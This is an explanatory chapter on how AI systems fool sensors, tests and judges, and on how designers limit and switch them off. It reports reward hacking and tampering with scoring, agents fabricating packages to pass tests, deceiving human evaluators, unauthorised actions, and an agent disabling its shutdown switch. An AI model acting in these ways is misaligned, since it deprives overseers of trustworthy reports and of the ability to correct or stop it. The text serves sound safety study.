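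A network can also start correctly and then move away from the intended state, which engineers call drift. Traffic grows, a cable degrades, or another service starts competing for the same processor. Hossain and Aljoby (2026), in *AI-driven Intent-Based Networking Approach for Self-configuration of Next Generation Networks*, write that drift first appears as weak but persistent changes in measurements such as delay or processor load. They propose a monitoring loop:

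1. Software continuously collects measurements and the current settings.
2. It compares them with each intent.
3. It estimates which intents are at risk, how soon they will fail and what the likely cause is.
4. A language model ranks possible corrections.
5. The system carries out the chosen correction and measures again.

The same loop would work in a house. Suppose a radiator valve sticks and the bedroom settles 0.3 degrees below its target temperature, while single readings from its sensor vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. One reading is not enough to detect the fault. If the errors are independent, the average of *n* readings has a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*. For 100 readings that is 0.05 degrees, small enough to make a 0.3-degree drop clear. But at one reading every ten minutes, collecting 100 takes about 17 hours.

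The system could react faster by raising an alarm at any single reading that is far too low. Suppose the limit is three standard deviations, or 1.5 degrees. If errors are normally distributed, a healthy room gives such a reading about once in 740 checks. A system that checks every minute, or 1,440 times a day, would raise about two false alarms a day. A test that rarely gives a false alarm when somebody runs it once can give too many when a machine runs it constantly.

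Separate intents also affect one another. If one program overloads a server, every service on that server slows down, and several intents appear in the measurements to be failing independently. A system that corrects each of them separately may move work around without fixing the cause. Hossain and Aljoby call the other services "victims" and want the loop to distinguish them from the source of the problem. They have also developed a detector, LEAD-Drift (2026), which learns a risk score from data to spot drift in real time. They describe their early work on predicting failures as promising, but it comes from controlled scenarios, and they still consider how best to test it on real measurements an open question.

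The loop has to finish before the situation changes again. Some controllers in mobile networks have between 10 milliseconds and one second to collect the data, decide, act and observe the result. Of the 139 groups of papers that Li and colleagues reviewed, 50 claim that their system fits a control loop or time limit, but only four support this with measurements that match the claim. In one of their own tests, a system met a ten-second limit for every request that arrived alone. When about five requests arrived each second, it met the limit for none of them, because the decisions had to queue.

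## When the sensor, the test or the judge is misled

A monitoring loop acts on measurements, and a database test depends on the accuracy of the records it compares. Random errors in these data average out over enough readings, but errors that the system itself causes may not. If such an error raises the score, the search keeps the plan that produced it.

### From the house to the verdict

A verifier never has direct access to the state. It receives a reading, which depends on the state but also on other things, and turns that reading into a verdict:

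true state → reading → verdict.

The table follows three of the household controller's plans along this chain on a cold day, with illustrative temperatures.

| | Plan A (night charging) | Plan B (heat only the hallway) | Plan D (lamp beside the sensor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 19 °C | 12 °C | 12 °C |
| Hallway | 19 °C | 19 °C | 12 °C |
| Air around the sensor | 19 °C | 19 °C | 19 °C |
| Reading | 19 °C | 19 °C | 19 °C |
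| Verdict | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Under plan D, the reading is accurate for the air around the sensor but does not reflect the temperature of the house, so a more accurate thermometer would not help. Plan B gets the same reading without disturbing the sensor. A controller with wider access could also alter the stored reading or the program that compares it with 19.

Suppose the user starts out thinking that a warm house and a cold one are equally likely. An undisturbed sensor shows 19 degrees or more in 99% of warm houses and 1% of cold ones, so after a good reading the user can be 99% sure that the house is warm. Now suppose that, when the house is cold, the controller produces a good reading anyway with probability *t*. Then

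P(warm | good reading) = 0.99 / (0.99 + *t* + 0.01(1 − *t*)).

With *t* = 0.2 this falls to 83%, and with *t* = 1 it is about 50%, so the user learns nothing from the reading. Taking more readings doesn't help, because the lamp warms the sensor all night.

### The claw and the camera

A person who judges a system's behaviour is also part of such a chain. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method, developed with DeepMind, for training an agent without a written goal. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the one closer to what they want. A program then finds the reward function that best explains these choices, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximise it. The person keeps comparing more pairs of clips, chosen where the program's predictions are least certain.

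A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which a person made in less than an hour. The robot practised for the equivalent of about 70 hours. The method suits backflips because they are easy to recognise but hard to specify.

Grasping an object was harder to judge. One robot placed its claw between the camera and the object, which fooled the evaluators into thinking it had a grip. The clip was accurate, but a flat picture from one position doesn't show depth. The problem could be fixed only after someone noticed that the claw was empty. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge distance, which solved it. A second camera at the side would presumably have worked too.

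Dharna and colleagues describe another case, from 2017, in which the system produced the evidence itself. A program called CycleGAN was learning to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, and researchers tested it by comparing the restored photograph with the original. A plain map can't hold all the detail of a photograph, so the program hid the missing detail in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see. In one restored photograph, black dots reappeared on a roof where the map showed only grey. The comparison was accurate, but it was no longer evidence that the program had learned to translate between photographs and maps as the researchers intended.

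### What audits of software agents find

An agent that works with software often has access to the files, records or network connections that its test relies on. The earlier figures from *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, from 0% to 13.9% of runs, came from its standard tasks. The benchmark also has harder versions, which take more work to complete honestly but offer the same shortcuts. All 13 models used the shortcuts more often on these versions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3%, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0% to 1.2% and 1.8%, respectively. The increases for the two Claude models could be due to chance, but chance alone is unlikely to have raised the rates of all 13 models.

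Exploits also rose sharply when a job had five linked steps. The fifth step is the first whose result the agent can't check for itself, which may make a shortcut more attractive. That could plausibly explain the rise, but longer jobs differ in other ways too. The rates for separate types of task are less reliable. The paper reports a rate of 0.4% for DeepSeek-V3 on one type, but with the stated number of runs, a single exploit would give a rate of at least 1%.

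In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), Luo, Luu and colleagues checked whether agents had earned their passes. They work at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. They call a pass "unearned" if the agent didn't solve the intended task. Some unearned passes are just the fault of a weak test. The researchers counted one as a violation only if they had evidence that the agent had knowingly exploited something and that this was relevant to its grade.

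They audited 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. The table gives the results for SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents repair and extend real software.

| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

These figures cover only tasks that the model passed, and a task counts if even one of several passing attempts contained a violation. Fable 5's 73% therefore doesn't mean that it cheats in 73% of its work. In most violations, the model obtained an existing solution that the test environment had left accessible. The rates also depend on the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was about 13% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents.

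Luo and colleagues don't attribute the recent fall in the violation rate to better alignment, because the models didn't all have the same access to the network and to old files. A model that stops exploiting a task may also fail it, which removes the task from the comparison. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had violations on 12 of those 13. But this explains little of the fall, because Fable 5's violation rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that both models passed.

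### When an honest pass is impossible

Auditors can avoid judging an agent's motives by making an honest pass impossible. Matter (2026) did this in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a supervised project at Uppsala University. Most software depends on packages that other people wrote. A set-up agent installs these packages and runs the software's tests, and a pass normally means the software is ready to use. Matter built small projects that needed a package the agent could not obtain, so the tests could pass only if the agent invented a replacement or changed the tests.

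In SetupX, an existing set-up program, the agent fabricated the missing package in all 16 runs that had no rule against it and in 15 of the 24 runs where the prompt explicitly prohibited it. Some agents mentioned the rule just before breaking it. One called its replacement "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". SetupX and a second program, Repo2Run, recorded most of the fabricated set-ups as successes.

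Matter then built a simpler agent to compare remedies. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended in fabrication with each of two models.

| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 16 | 16 |
| A way to report problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against reward hacking | 16 | 16 |
| The policy and a way to report problems | 16 | 5 |
| The same, with a rule that named fabricated packages | 2 | 0 |
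| A direct prohibition in the prompt | 3 | 0 |
| The prohibition and a way to report problems, with the run ending after a report | 0 | 0 |

Giving the agents a way to report problems had no effect unless they were also told exactly which behaviour was forbidden. With the direct prohibition alone, Qwen fabricated in only three of the 16 runs, but in the other 13 it worked until the 60-step limit, apparently because it lacked a clear way to stop.

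The best combination did no visible harm to ordinary work, since the agents correctly set up a control project in every graded run and reported no false problems there. But it didn't transfer easily to Repo2Run, where it worked only after Matter replaced the program's prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing tests.

The samples are small. An agent with a true fabrication rate of 17% would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 16 runs without fabricating anything. Matter also tested only two models and two impossible projects in this comparison.

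### One model and three time horizons

Exploits can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026), which tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's standard set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model so far.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
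|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR can measure reliably |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards the runs with cheating (three successes out of six) and 70% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of that length would then be beyond the model's horizon, exactly at it or well within it, respectively.

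Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

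METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was obvious enough to detect. It would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. This makes it hard to interpret the auditors' finding of no cheating by GPT-6 Astra on SWE-Bench Pro. The model may have behaved better, had less opportunity to cheat, or cheated in ways the auditors missed.

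When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, their most common reason for joining in was to learn how the program scoring them worked so that they could trick or tamper with it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research.

### Repairing the test

The most direct remedy is to remove the agent's access to whatever the test relies on. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, stricter grading and tighter limits on the files agents could read reduced exploits from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%. The success rate fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%, so agents could still complete the tasks without cheating.

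A repair can also block one route and leave another open. Luo and colleagues repaired three tasks and tested each repair by repeating the recorded exploit. One early repair passed this check, but the protected material was still available elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts found it. They therefore recommend running agents on the repaired task again and auditing any new passes. The new runs also show whether the task can still be solved honestly. In another repaired task, nine new attempts by three models produced only one pass, which was honest.

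Many tests need repair. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated practice tasks for training agents and had a language model inspect them. Before any repairs, the model judged 76.4% of the tasks' verifiers too weak to ensure a correct solution.

### Adding a second sensor

Where a designer can't protect one sensor completely, a second may catch what the first misses. If each sensor misses a fault with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

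P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

As with two checks on a plan, two sensors that each miss *p* = 10% of faults will both miss 1% of faults if their misses are independent, but 10% if they always miss the same ones.

A manufacturer could estimate ρ from ordinary faults such as flat batteries and loose wires, and find it close to zero. But that estimate is a poor guide to what happens when a controller searches for ways to satisfy both sensors. If two thermometers hang side by side in the hallway, one lamp can warm both. The hallway lamp would not warm a thermometer in a bedroom, but the controller could put a second lamp there, and running two lamps costs much less than heating a house.

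A different kind of sensor is harder to mislead in this way. Suppose the house loses 0.15 kilowatts of heat for every degree it is warmer inside than outside. Keeping it at 19 degrees when it is 2 degrees outside takes 0.15 × 17 = 2.55 kilowatts, or about 61 kilowatt-hours a day. If the heating meter shows only 5 kilowatt-hours, the hallway reading can't describe the whole house. Plan D's low bill is therefore a warning sign, although it counts as a success under the written goal.

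This check works only if the controller can't alter the meter's records and someone knows roughly how much heat the house loses. A separate instrument isn't necessarily independent of what it measures. An oscilloscope revealed the circuits that had become radios, but some of Layzell's earlier circuits had worked only because of an electrical path through the oscilloscope.

### Good readings for unusual reasons

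A verifier can also check why the readings are good. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger and colleagues, 2023) studies this with four sets of text examples. In each set, several measurements indicate whether some outcome has happened, and a language model learns to predict the measurements. Sometimes all the measurements are positive because the outcome happened, and sometimes because something tampered with them. The detector has some examples known to be free of tampering, and must use the model's internal calculations to separate real successes from false ones in the rest.

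In the household, the detector might learn from days when the user was at home and felt that the house was warm. On those days, the controller's internal calculations would connect a reading of 19 degrees with the boiler. If on a later day they connected it with a lamp instead, the detector should raise an alarm, even if nobody had foreseen that a lamp could affect the reading.

Simple techniques beat the baselines but left considerable room for improvement. Roger and colleagues say that researchers still need to build datasets closer to real tampering. An unusual reason also isn't necessarily a bad one. Krenn's program reached ten dimensions of entanglement by a route he had not considered, and this kind of detector might well have flagged it.

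### Asking the system what it knows

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 Alignment Research Center report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people approve a series if the predicted video looks good. But the video could look just as good if a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. A system that predicts this video correctly may well represent the theft somewhere in its internal calculations. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge.

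"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers training a second program, called a reporter, to read the vault system's calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on cases where they can check the answer. The main counterexample is a reporter that works out what a person watching the camera would believe, and says that. It could do as well in training as a reporter that translates what the system represents about the vault.

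| Case | Translator's answer | Answer of the reporter that imitates a person |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there and the camera shows it | Yes | Yes |
| The diamond is gone and the camera shows an empty stand | No | No |
| The diamond is gone and the camera shows a picture of it | No | Yes |

If the training cases are all like the top two rows, both reporters score equally well in training. If people unknowingly include a case like the bottom row and label it "yes", the imitator scores better. Preferring the simpler reporter may not help, because predicting a person's answer might be simpler than translating the system's internal calculations. Christiano and colleagues considered many other training strategies and found a possible counterexample to each. They were looking for a method that works even in the worst case, so their failure to find one doesn't show that simple methods usually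 fail.

Later experiments were somewhat encouraging. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues found a way to read answers from a language model's internal activity without any labelled examples, by requiring that a statement and its negation get opposite answers. On average, this was about 4% more accurate than asking the model directly. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. These errors lowered the models' scores on a standard measure of how well true answers are separated from false ones. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity recovered 89% of the difference, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on.

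So a model that gave a wrong answer often still contained the correct one. But the researchers had created the errors themselves and knew the correct answers, whereas nobody would know the correct answer for a vault whose camera had been fooled.

### Learning from people who see only part of the result

Training on human feedback can make these problems worse. Leon Lang and colleagues analysed this in 2024, in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Past analyses had assumed that people see everything relevant when they rate an agent's behaviour. Lang and colleagues instead assume that people see only part of it and rate what they believe happened. On average,

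apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate.

Ordinary training on feedback favours the policy with the highest apparent value. If that policy is worse than the best one, the equation allows only two explanations, and both can apply. People may overestimate the chosen policy more than they would the best one, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. Or people may underestimate it less because the agent has put effort into making a good impression, which they call overjustification.

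Suppose a woman manages her elderly father's heating from another city. She sees the bill and the hallway temperature reading, and takes 30 euros off her rating of any plan that doesn't also show her the bedroom temperatures, in case the bedrooms are cold. She doesn't know how much heat the house needs, so a low bill doesn't make her suspicious. A cold house is as bad for her as losing 200 euros.

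| Plan | Saving | True value | What she believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (night charging) | 40 euros | 40 | 10 |
| A, with bedroom displays that cost 15 euros a month | 25 euros | 25 | 25 |
| D (lamp beside the sensor) | 110 euros | −90 | 80 |

Training on her ratings would select the lamp. If the lamp were unavailable, it would select the displays, although plan A without them is worth more. The example leaves out the peace of mind the displays give her, which would make them worth having if she values it at more than 15 euros.

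Lang and colleagues also examined training methods that account for the evaluator's limited view. With such a method, the feedback is sometimes enough to work out what the evaluator really wants, but in other realistic cases no amount of feedback is enough.

### Using a second model as a judge

A person who can't read a long record of an agent's work might ask another model to read it. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than people paid to review code, but it also described bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

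Luo and colleagues used model judges for their 2026 audit. One judge read the agent's actions, its submission and the test's output, then gave a verdict. A second judge looked for evidence against that verdict, and another model settled any disagreement. This changed the verdict in 7.9% of cases. To check the judges, two of the researchers independently classified 39 runs as honest, as violations or as other unearned passes. They agreed on 31, and the judges' verdicts matched theirs on all 31.

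That result is good, but it covers only cases clear enough for two people to agree on and leaves out the eight hardest. The same researcher was stricter in every disagreement, so people also need to agree on what counts as an honest pass before they can tell whether a model judges well.

In Matter's experiments, however, SetupX accepted most of the fabrications, even though it uses several models to check a finished set-up, including one that looks for problems and another that weighs the evidence. Matter also cites *ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 study of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. That study found that model monitors were less effective on complex software than on simple tasks.

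Reading an agent's reasoning helps a judge only when the agent writes down what it is doing. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, agents that showed their reasoning gave an explicit rationale for 72% of their exploits, so a judge relying on those explanations would have missed the rest. Agents can also help by reporting problems themselves. In a study by Gomez and colleagues that Matter cites, monitoring the agents' reasoning revealed 38.2% of the defects in the tasks, and adding the agents' reports raised this to 48.3%.

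Even a fairly inaccurate judge can save a person a lot of work. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 passing runs are unearned, and that a judge flags 90% of those and 5% of the earned ones. It would flag 45 unearned passes and about 48 earned ones. A person could then read 93 runs instead of 1,000, though about half would be false alarms. The person would never see the five unearned passes the judge missed unless they also read a random sample of the runs it accepted.

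## Limiting, stopping and undoing what the system does

The judge in the last example missed five unearned passes, which would go into use along with the earned ones. Any check in the cycle can be wrong, and the damage a wrong verdict can do depends first on how much the system can reach.

### Giving the system only what the task needs

Least privilege, a basic rule of computer security, is to give a program only the access its task requires. The household controller's access might be divided like this.

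| | Needed to cut the electricity bill | Not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Electricity prices, room temperatures, the car's charge | Email, camera recordings |
| Accounts | The electricity supplier's, to read the tariff | The bank's, the gym's |
| Actions | Setting the radiators and the charging hours | Switching lamps, unlocking doors |

Limiting a controller's access to devices blocks some plans that no one foresaw. A controller that can't switch lamps can't choose plan D, even if nobody has thought of putting a lamp beside a sensor. But plan B (heating only the hallway) and plan C (never charging the car) use only the radiators and the charger, which the task requires. To exclude those plans, the designer has to limit what the controller may do with these devices. For example, the designer might let it set bedrooms only between 16 and 21 degrees, and choose when the car charges but not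 how much.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends limiting an agent to the resources, operations and times its job requires. Credentials should expire when the job is done. The software should check permissions at every request, because an approval given at start-up may be out of date. An agent should not be able to change its own permissions or write to the logs that record what it did.

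In one of the guidance's invented scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access across the file system so that it can install security patches. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow both. With write access only to the folders that patches go into, it could not have deleted the logs.

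A permission limits the system only as far as the other computer enforces it. At the gym, permission to change the user's own entry in effect let the system change anyone's. Even when limits on which accounts it can use are well enforced, the system can still make mistakes within those accounts. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets, each with a trap that might lead the agent to do something unauthorised, such as writing to the wrong record or contacting the wrong person. The agents did something unauthorised in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4% for the other traps. Because every task contained a trap, these figures are a poor guide to how often this happens in everyday work, but they show that an agent can do damage even when it has only the access it needs.

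### What narrower access costs

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a user could make an agent safe by giving it no credentials, but it would then be of little use. The same trade-off applies to each permission, though limiting the range of an action can keep most of the benefit that a ban would lose. Suppose control of the radiators would save the household another 30 euros a month, but brings a 1% monthly risk of a frozen pipe that costs 5,000 euros to repair. The expected loss is 50 euros a month, so the user should refuse. If the radiators have a frost guard that the controller cannot override, and this cuts the risk to 0.1%, the expected loss falls to 5 euros and the permission is worth granting.

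The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to extend their access in stages, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. It also suggests asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or needs doing at all. This advice is sensible for a power station, but for a private user it excludes much of what makes an agent attractive, such as handling payments and correspondence.

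Someone also has to work out which permissions a task needs. GoEX, a program that runs the actions a language model proposes, keeps the user's credentials in a local store and releases only those that a request seems to need. The version that Patil and colleagues describe looks for the name of a service in the request, so a request to send a Slack message releases the Slack credentials but not the bank's. This method is crude, since a request to ask a colleague on Slack about a bank's opening hours might release both. Patil and colleagues note that a person who lists the permissions beforehand gives a stronger guarantee than a model that guesses them, but the list covers only the tasks that person thought of.

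### Penalising side effects

A penalty for side effects is meant to work without any list of what matters. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the system at each step

task reward − β · *d*(*s*; *s*′),

where *s* is the present state, *s*′ is a baseline state for comparison, *d* measures how far apart they are, and β sets how much this counts. The usual baseline is doing nothing, so *s*′ is how things would stand if the system had not acted.

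Their measure, relative reachability, asks how many states the system has put out of reach:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) · Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0),

summed over every state *x* in the set of all states, *S*. *R*(*s*; *x*) is how easily the system can get from *s* to *x*. It is 1 if the system is already there, shrinks by a fixed factor for every step it needs, and is 0 if it can never get there.

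Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised this from states to goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the system some extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could achieve them. For an action *a* in state *s*, the system gets

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅).

Here *R*(*s*, *a*) is the task reward, ∅ is doing nothing, and *Q*ᵢ is the best score the system could still get on extra goal *i* after the action. λ has the same function as β.

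Suppose the user tells the controller to clear last winter's heating records out of its main folder. The controller can move the records to an archive or delete them. The table shows how easily it could then bring about each of three states, with the value multiplied by 0.9 for each further step.

| State to reach | After doing nothing | After archiving | After deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| File in the main folder | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
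| File in the archive | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| File gone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

Relative reachability counts only decreases, so the penalty is 0.1/3, or about 0.03, for archiving and (1 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.63, for deleting. Attainable utility preservation, with the three states as the extra goals, also counts increases. Its penalty is 0.2/2.8, or about 0.07, for archiving and 2/2.8, or about 0.71, for deleting.

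If clearing the folder is worth 1 and deleting the file is worth 1.05 because it also frees some space, a controller without a penalty deletes it. With λ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' tests, archiving is worth 0.95 and deleting 0.57, so the controller archives the file without needing to be told that the records are valuable.

### Early tests of the penalties

Both teams tested their penalties in tiny grid worlds. In one, an agent had to push a box aside to reach a goal, and the shortest route left the box permanently stuck in a corner. Both penalties led the agent to take the longer route. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, failed. It applied in full to any move that could not be exactly reversed, so it penalized the shortest route no more than the longer one.

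Turner and colleagues generated their extra goals at random, and found that as few as five were enough. This is surprising, because random goals contain no information about what the designer wants. Their explanation is that goals are connected. Breaking a machine, for example, interferes with nearly everything anyone might do with it. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. With a single random goal, the agent completed its tasks while avoiding many side effects.

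These results are now mainly of historical interest. Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing all pairs of states, and a house described by 200 yes-or-no facts has about 10^60 states.

### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline turned out to matter a great deal. Krakovna and colleagues compared three.

| Baseline | What the present state is compared with | What went wrong |
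|---|---|---|
| Starting state | How things stood when the agent began | It took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a diner could not eat it |
| Inaction | How things would stand if the agent had never acted | It saved a vase from falling off a belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | How things would stand if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Neither of these |

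The agent in the first row treated the diner's meal as damage, since eating is irreversible. A household controller with this baseline might try to stop people from using up the milk. In the second row, the vase would have broken without the agent, so it counted as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stayed intact. Most versions of the two penalties produced the behaviour in the second row, but one that penalised only irreversible changes did not.

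Stepwise inaction did best, but Krakovna and colleagues point out a weakness. If a car on a winding road does nothing for a moment, it crashes. Spilling coffee on the seats changes nothing compared with that crash, so it incurs no penalty. The remedy is a better default, such as following the road, but somebody has to define it separately for each kind of task.

Comparing one step at a time also misses delayed effects. In one of Turner and colleagues' worlds, the agent would be shut down unless it disabled a switch within two steps. Disabling the switch immediately scored 250 on an extra goal of staying on. Doing nothing for one step scored 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next. The penalty therefore reflected a difference of only 1, even though the agent would have been shut down if it had kept doing nothing. An agent using the simplest version of the method disabled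 the switch. To detect such delayed effects, the system has to predict what would happen if it did nothing for several steps, which requires a good model of the world.

A more basic objection is that the penalty for a large change is the same whether or not the user wants it. If the user asks the controller to delete the heating records for good, perhaps because they show when the house is empty, the penalty is still 0.71 before it is multiplied by λ. With λ at 0.67, the controller deletes them. With λ at 2, deletion is worth 1 − 1.43 = −0.43, so the controller does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. They rely on a task reward large enough to outweigh the penalty, so the designer has to know roughly how much each request is worth. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes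 useful. That is reasonable for one repeated task, but different requests may need different values of λ.

### Penalties for language-model agents

Recent work keeps the idea without trying to measure every possible future. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the extra goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models. The software penalises an action in proportion to how differently the overseers score it from a cautious default, such as doing nothing. It also adjusts λ as it runs. If the user will tolerate harm in 1% of actions, each harmful action raises λ by 99 times as much as each harmless one lowers it, so the harm rate settles at about 1% or less. On a modified set of coding tasks, weaker overseers held back a stronger agent that was deliberately working against them. But the guarantee covers only the long-run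 average, and λ rises only after somebody has noticed harm, so the guarantee doesn't rule out an irreversible first harm, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

Other researchers penalise particular harms. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do one another favours outside the intended workflow, some of which damage the work of an uninvolved team. A penalty for such damage cut the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the improvement came from helping less. Telling the agents which piece of code had broken the other team's tests looked more promising, because they could then grant the favour more safely.

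*RLVP* (2026) trains agents with penalties for breaking stated rules, such as a rule to read a record before changing it. In one test this cut harmful actions to about a sixth, but the model hardly ever completed the tasks with or without the penalty, and an agent that achieves almost nothing may be easy to keep harmless. Simpler tasks provide better evidence, because violations fell close to zero while success stayed high. The method still penalises only what somebody has written down, so the original hope of covering everything the user forgot to mention remains unfulfilled.

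### A reason to accept the off switch

If limits and penalties fail, someone may have to stop the system. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments. But a system cannot achieve its goal once it is switched off, so a sufficiently capable one has a reason to prevent the shutdown, even if no one programmed it to preserve itself.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system would leave its off switch enabled. The system is designed to do what is best for the user but is uncertain what that is. It has a plan and three options: carry out the plan without letting the user intervene, drop it, or propose it and let the user decide.

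Suppose the plan is worth +10 or −20 to the user, with equal probability. Carrying it out is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 on average, and dropping it is worth 0. If the user makes the decision, and always correctly, the plan goes ahead only when it is good, which is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 on average. The system therefore does best by leaving the decision to the user.

Users make mistakes. If a user wrongly stops a good plan or wrongly allows a bad one with probability *e*, letting them decide is worth

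0.5 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.5 × *e* × 20 = 5 − 15*e*.

The table compares this plan with one worth +20 or −10.

| | Plan worth +10 or −20 | Plan worth +20 or −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry it out without asking | −5 | 5 |
| Drop it | 0 | 0 |
| User decides, no errors | 5 | 10 |
| User decides, 20% errors | 2 | 7 |
| User decides, 40% errors | −1 | 4 |

With 40% errors, the system should stop consulting the user about either plan. It drops the first plan, which is harmless. It carries out the second without asking the user, because acting alone is worth 5 and asking is worth only 4.

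In general, the system's incentive to leave the switch alone is

Δ = E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where *U* is the plan's value to the user and π(*U*) is the probability that the user lets it go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the user always decides correctly, and that it is above zero if the system also thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

The result therefore depends on the system being unsure. Suppose it is 99% certain that a plan is worth +10 and allows a 1% chance of −20. Acting alone is worth 9.7, and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, where *e* is the user's error rate, so the system bypasses any user who errs more than about 2% of the time. A completely certain system would bypass any user who ever makes a mistake. This can be the right decision. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler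 to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the system may be wrong to be so certain, and then it ignores the user when the user's correction is needed.

Making the system as unsure as possible about what the user wants would stop it from interfering with its off switch, but would also leave it of little use. The loss of usefulness grows with the number of options the system has to choose from.

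Later papers have concentrated on users who make mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that one can treat any irrational person as a rational person with different wishes. This makes the mathematics easier, but a press of the switch may then reflect those other wishes rather than what is good for the person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the user is not fully rational, a system will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. As the table shows, uncertainty alone is not enough.

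The model also depends on other conditions that real systems may not meet. The system must be trying to do what is best for the user, because one that pursues a fixed written goal has no reason to learn from the user's decision whether to switch it off. That decision must also be the system's only way to learn more. Otherwise, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, the system might disable the switch, get the information elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

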